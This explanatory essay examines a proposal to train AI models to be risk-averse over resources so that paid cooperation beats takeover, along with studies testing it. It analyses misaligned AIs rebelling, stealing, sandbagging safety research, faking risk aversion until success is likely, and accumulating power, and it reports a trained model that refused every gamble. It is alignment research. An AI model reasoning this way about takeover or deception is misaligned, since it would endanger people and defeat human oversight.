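The two curves that fit Opus 5's answer have very different implications for a takeover, so developers could make a takeover far less attractive to a model if they could choose its curve. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend that developers try this by training models towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over resources.

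Developers would still aim first for a model with good goals. Risk aversion is a fallback in case they fail. If a model instead wanted paperclips, for example, people could pay it modest sums to cooperate and let it spend the money on paperclips, subject to some vetting. A sufficiently risk-averse model would prefer those payments to a risky attempt at total control.

### The price of cooperation

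Suppose a misaligned AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. People have promised to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance they will. If its utility were linear in resources, they would have to promise it about 98% of what it could win by rebelling to persuade it to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill point out that such a large offer would be ruinously expensive, could help the AI seize the rest, and might not be believable.

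Now give the AI a CARA curve with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. A successful rebellion gives it a utility of almost exactly 1, however large the prize, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. It cooperates for a payment of x dollars when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x has to exceed 100 × ln(51), or $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill put the figure at about $394, which is the smallest whole number of dollars that works. For any coefficient α, chance of success p and chance of payment q, the condition is

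x > (1/α) × ln[q / (q − p)]

provided that q is greater than p. If it isn't, no offer is large enough.

| Chance of payment, against a 50% chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed with α = 0.01 | Payment needed with α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | $622 | $6.2 million |
| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million |
| 90% | $81 | $810,000 |

These sums are the present value of all future payments. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second would earn about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged customers in 2026. With the smaller coefficient, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and its wage is about $1,000 a day, which people could still afford if its work were valuable enough.

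Paying more than the minimum gives people some protection if they misjudge the AI's utility curve, but it does little to make up for the AI's lack of trust that it will be paid. If the AI thinks payment is 51% likely, an offer of $394 keeps it from rebelling when its chance of success is at most 50.01%, and an offer of a billion dollars would raise that limit only to 51%. Persuading the AI that payment was 90% likely would do far more to prevent rebellion.

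People can promise small sums more credibly than large ones, because the AI knows they can afford them and can see whether they have paid before. But an AI may still doubt an offer, because developers control most of what it sees and testers often make false offers. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving some channels for honest offers, publicising the commitments, and perhaps setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. They would also pay every running copy of a model, since a copy might not care about money that goes to another.

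### Why too much caution leads to small thefts

A higher coefficient would make rebellion even less attractive, but it could also lead the AI to choose a small, safe theft over cooperation, because an AI that cares about little beyond its first few dollars will choose the most certain way to get them. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, but would give up its 51% chance of $394 by doing so. With α = 0.01, theft has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperation 0.50, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, the figures are 0.63 and 0.51, so it steals. The switch comes at an α of about 0.07.

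Even with the intended coefficient, α = 0.01, an AI facing the same odds would steal $71 instead of waiting for the $394. It wouldn't steal the $71 if it were 99% sure of its pay, so greater trust that it will be paid helps prevent small thefts as well as rebellion.

### What the payments could buy

Thornley and MacAskill would first pay AIs to reveal their own misalignment. An AI free to spend its money as it liked would show what it valued, and researchers could then study it. They would also pay AIs to do safety research. A misaligned AI has a reason to do this research badly, since good work could reduce its chance of taking over. If solving a problem cut that chance from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return. The AI with α = 0.01 would solve it for about $2.

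People may be unable to judge the research until years later, so they could promise the AI a bonus to be paid once they can judge it. If the AI expected good work to eliminate its chance of rebelling, and thought the bonus had a 51% chance of arriving in five years, it would want about $633. The AI should then try to produce work that people will still approve of later. But if it thinks people are unlikely to survive or keep their promises that long, the bonus will have little effect.

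A risk-averse AI could still be useful for risky projects, because it is cautious only with its own resources. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and pay them in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. An AI's employer could pay it the same way.

### Paying models during training

The simplest ways to instill a CARA curve use existing techniques, such as training a model on examples of cautious choices. Thornley and MacAskill also propose offering models real gambles. A trainer might offer a choice between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the target curve, then run the gamble and let the model spend its winnings. With α = 0.01, the model should choose the gamble, which is worth $4.88 on the target curve and $5 to a risk-neutral agent. Because prizes this small hardly distinguish the target curve from risk neutrality,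 trainers need larger ones.

Existing wealth and unrelated risks don't affect the choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). This makes training easier, because the trainer can mark an answer right or wrong without knowing how much the model thinks it owns or expects to earn.

A more ambitious method, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, pays the model throughout its ordinary training. The trainer sets the payments so that every point of reward adds the same amount to the target utility. If a point is worth 0.1 units of utility and α is 0.01, the first point earns the model $10.54, the fifth $18.23 and the ninth $69.31. Behaviour that maximises average reward then also maximises expected CARA utility over money, even if nobody knows what probabilities the model assigns. The method has no effect where the total reward can take only two values, although a trainer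 could avoid this limitation by letting the model bet on its own success.

The exact match between reward and utility is also a weakness, because a model that cared only about its tasks, and not about money, would score as well as one with the intended utility curve. High scores would therefore not show that the model valued money in the intended way.

### From $100 prizes to astronomical ones

Trainers can afford to offer real gambles only when the prizes are small, and they can't safely offer a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on caution about small gambles carrying over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of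 magnitude larger. (The questions told models to treat such sums as standing for a correspondingly vast quantity of resources.)

In the astronomical gambles, a "cooperate" option offers a good chance of a moderate prize and fits the CARA curve with α = 0.01. A "rebel" option has a higher expected value but a lower chance of success. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Training method | How it works | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
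|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates 1,000 worked answers that apply the CARA formula | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in 300 of the questions the best options are exactly tied | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour the CARA answer over the risk-neutral one in 600 pairs | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers shift the model's internal activity in a direction linked to risk aversion | 39% |

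Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models, a Gemma model and a Llama model. They also trained a reward model, which scores other models' answers, to rate cautious reasoning above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious. It did so in 99.6% of pairs, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

The rise from 2% to 70% is large, especially over such a range of stakes, but the model still rebels in nearly a third of cases. If ten copies each made such a choice independently, all ten would cooperate about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

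The result also doesn't establish the model's preferences, because the model may have learned how to answer this kind of question without acquiring an attitude to risk that would affect what it does elsewhere. The examples taught it to work through a formula, and the test questions had the same format, with options and probabilities laid out in a list.

### Giving a model a cautious character

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, by Arav Dhoot and colleagues, tried to instil a general disposition instead. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 statements, mostly about the model's attitude to its own resources, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of a model, the teacher, had this text in its prompt. A second copy, without the text, answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, and was trained to choose words closer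 to those the teacher would have used. None of the questions listed gambles with numerical probabilities.

They trained four models on each of 12 versions of the constitution. For comparison, they trained each model with three of the methods from RiskAverseOOD. The table shows the average share of cooperative choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | Best character training | Teacher with the same constitution | Best comparison method |
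|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |

All four models could behave as the constitution described when they were given it, but only the Gemma models fully internalised it. The comparison slightly favours character training, since it takes the best of 12 versions against the best of three other methods. Statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures for it to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

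The Qwen models did much better when the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task or describing the odds in words. Averaged over four new formats, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the comparison methods. This may be partly because the new formats left out the standard test's instruction to think briefly and not explain calculations. On the Gemma models, at least one comparison method did better than character training in the new formats.

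#### Caution that goes too far

Gemma-4-31B, which had the highest score in the standard test, had learned a cruder rule than the CARA curve. Dhoot and colleagues gave it 64 gambles that a CARA agent would accept. It accepted all of them before training and refused all of them afterwards. When it had to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option, the right share for the gamble ranged from 8% to 69%. The model always put too little into the gamble, typically nothing, and it usually answered in a word or two. A model that always refuses to gamble will do very well on tests where refusing is correct. It could also be open to the small thefts that an excessively cautious AI prefers.

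The same version's caution did extend to computing time, another resource it might want. Its share of CARA choices on questions about computing time rose from 23% to 81%. The share hardly changed on questions about a user's money, which may be what the researchers wanted, because under the constitution the model was supposed to follow users' own attitudes to risk there.

#### A stronger preference for immediate reward

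Training also made all four models more likely to choose an immediate reward over a larger later one. Averaged over the 12 versions, the share of such choices rose from 7% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 33% to 72% for Qwen3.8-27B. It rose by 13 and 19 percentage points for the two smaller models. Training on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, raised the share to 53% for Qwen3.8-27B but had little effect on the Gemma models. The cautious content therefore seems to cause much of the change.

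If the same impatience affected an AI's real decisions, deferred bonuses would have to be larger. For an AI that discounted the future by 50% a year, the $633 bonus for research would have to be about $3,000. An impatient AI would also have less reason to wait for better odds before attempting a takeover.

Other side effects were smaller or less consistent, and scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. *AI as Decision-Maker* found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty can also make models more cautious, though such training doesn't aim at any particular curve. Thornley worked on both RiskAverseOOD and the character-training study, so neither is an independent test of the proposal.

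### Would caution only delay an attempt?

A risk-averse AI that turns down a 20% chance of taking over might accept a 99.9% chance a few years later. Some critics would therefore prefer a less cautious AI, which might make clumsy early attempts that fail and alert everyone to the danger.

Defenders reply that an early attempt could succeed, and that people might dismiss a failed one as a malfunction. A cautious AI could meanwhile reveal its misalignment and help with safety research. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. They hope that by then people will have used earlier, weaker AIs to build trustworthy successors. The value of the delay therefore depends on how people use it. It would achieve little if the AI were too cautious to admit its misalignment in return for payment, or if developers kept retraining their models until none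 accepted such offers.

Savings could help restrain the AI. If it had $800 that it would lose in a failed rebellion, it would already have 99.97% of the utility it could ever get, and would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than that. But if it had spent the money on paperclips that would outlast it, it would have no savings to lose, and only future payments would restrain it.

The AI could also save its wages and gain control gradually. Thornley and MacAskill think this is unlikely because the AI would avoid risky investments. For example, if a CARA agent with α = 0.01 were offered the bet that a Kelly gambler used to multiply money, with a 60% chance of winning, it would stake about $20 a round whether it had $1,000 or $1 billion. Because its stake wouldn't grow with its wealth, its profits wouldn't compound, and it would expect to gain about $400 over 100 rounds.

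With α = 0.000001, however, the stake is about $200,000, which is no longer trivial. Risk aversion also doesn't stop an AI from collecting safe interest or steadily gaining influence because people rely on its work. CARA would discourage bold gambles much more than slow, safe accumulation.

### Would caution survive a real opportunity?

The tests give the model the odds and use hypothetical prizes. With a real opportunity, the AI would have to estimate the odds itself, and the choice might not look like a gamble. An ambitious AI that understood its training could also pretend to be risk-averse until it had a good chance of taking over, and training would reward the pretence.

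Thornley and MacAskill are hopeful mainly because risk aversion is a broad target and trainers can reward it accurately. An AI could value paperclips, staples or theorems and still be safe to deal with, as long as it was sufficiently risk-averse about resources. They add that a model may learn caution before it understands enough to deceive its trainers. They also cite an experiment in which a single training pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious.

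A model that quickly learns to make cautious choices hasn't necessarily acquired a lasting goal, though, and later training could weaken the habit. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what the AI ultimately values, because other ways of becoming cautious, such as forming false beliefs about what resources can buy, would hurt its performance elsewhere. The Gemma model that refused every gamble suggests that a model might instead learn a rule for questions about gambles without changing its wider goals.

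### Seizing control to make the future safer

A risk-averse AI might want control to prevent a catastrophe or make the future more predictable. Although people usually think of a takeover as the risky option, a successful one could protect the AI from anything humans might do later.

#### Preventing a catastrophe

Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It has a CARA utility function, with α = 0.01, over the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and a dollar buys one blue paperclip. There is a 20% chance that someone will make 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent this, and attempting one reduces the chance to 10%, so rebelling looks attractive to the AI.

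Thornley and MacAskill show why a payment of $394 can still be enough. If the AI cooperates with a 51% chance of being paid, there is a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without payment and a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe with 394 blue paperclips to offset it. On this curve, every 100 points of loss makes an outcome about 2.7 times worse, so the blue paperclips remove about 98% of the harm. The 10.2% chance is then about as bad as a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe without payment. Together with the 9.8%, the total is slightly less than the 10% chance of catastrophe from rebelling.

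The answer depends on people paying the AI even if the catastrophe happens. If the AI thought it had only a 40% chance of being paid after a catastrophe, cooperating would leave a 12% chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI isn't paid, and no sum would stop it from rebelling.

The same fear could make an AI disobey instructions. If it has a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay after a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make a catastrophe up to about ten times more likely, but not a thousand times. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare without other constraints. Such an AI might try to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate.

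#### Reducing variance

Even without a specific catastrophe, an AI may dislike sharing the world with people because their choices are unpredictable. Making a few paperclips might slightly change who meets whom, which children are born and what companies they found. An AI that cared about the total number of paperclips would then face enormous variation in that total whether it cooperated or rebelled and failed. A successful takeover would remove most of this variation, so decisive action could make the future more predictable.

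Thornley and MacAskill work through a case in which success would give the AI 1,000 extra paperclips and the odds are again 50% and 51%. Let M be the factor by which the variation multiplies e^(−αw), the AI's shortfall from its maximum utility, in every outcome except a successful takeover. The AI cooperates when

0.49M + 0.51M × e^(−0.01x) < 0.5M + 0.5e^(−10)

The left side is the expected shortfall from cooperating, and the right side is the expected shortfall from rebelling. Without variation, M is 1 and the AI wants resources worth 392.95 paperclips. As M grows without limit, this amount rises only to 393.18. Variation makes a failed rebellion worse too, and the 50% chance of failure slightly outweighs the 49% chance of cooperating without pay.

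The result requires people to be equally unpredictable after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. If cooperation exposed the AI's goal to enough extra variation to make M more than about 2% higher than after a failed rebellion, no payment could make up for it. Normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of about 20 paperclips would be enough. With a 90% chance of payment, M could be almost five times as high before the AI would rebel however large the payment. Increasing the AI's trust that it will be paid therefore protects against this problem more effectively than increasing the payment.

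### Would a reflective AI stay cautious?

An AI that preferred a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe might come to think its preferences were foolish. Thornley and MacAskill agree that these preferences look unwise but argue that the AI would have no clear reason to give them up, because the standard arguments against risk aversion don't apply to CARA.

The first of these arguments is the money pump. For example, an agent with linear utility that uses Buchak's rule with R(p) = p² might hold a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and $40 if it lands tails. It values this ticket at $55. It would pay $1 to change the tails prize to an 80% chance of $60, because it values the new ticket at $58.60. If the coin then lands tails, it values the 80% chance of $60 at only $38.40, so it pays another $1 to swap it for a sure $40. Compared with keeping the original ticket, the agent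 ends up $1 worse off if the coin lands heads and $2 worse off if it lands tails.

The agent changed its mind because the $100 it might have won affected how it judged the tails prize. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it judges each branch separately. With α = 0.01, it prefers the 80% chance of $60 both before and after the toss, so it refuses the second trade.

Repetition doesn't undermine CARA either. A CARA agent's certainty equivalent for a series of independent gambles is the sum of its certainty equivalents for each. With α = 0.01, it values Samuelson's bet of $200 against $100 at about −$36, and 100 such bets at about −$3,550. The agent with Buchak's rule, by contrast, accepted the 100 bets, so it could reason its way into acting as if it were risk-neutral.

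The same arithmetic applies when many copies each face one gamble and care about the total. Copies that care only about their own money could still share risks, since each would accept a small enough share of a favourable bet. Sharing a takeover would not help in the same way, because even a hundredth of the universe gives each copy almost all the utility it can get, and the chance of success stays the same.

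These replies remove some reasons for an AI to abandon its caution, but they don't give it a reason to stay cautious. An agent with linear utility satisfies the same axioms and resists the same money pumps. If a paperclip-making AI came to think that its billionth paperclip mattered as much as its first, it could become risk-neutral without being inconsistent.
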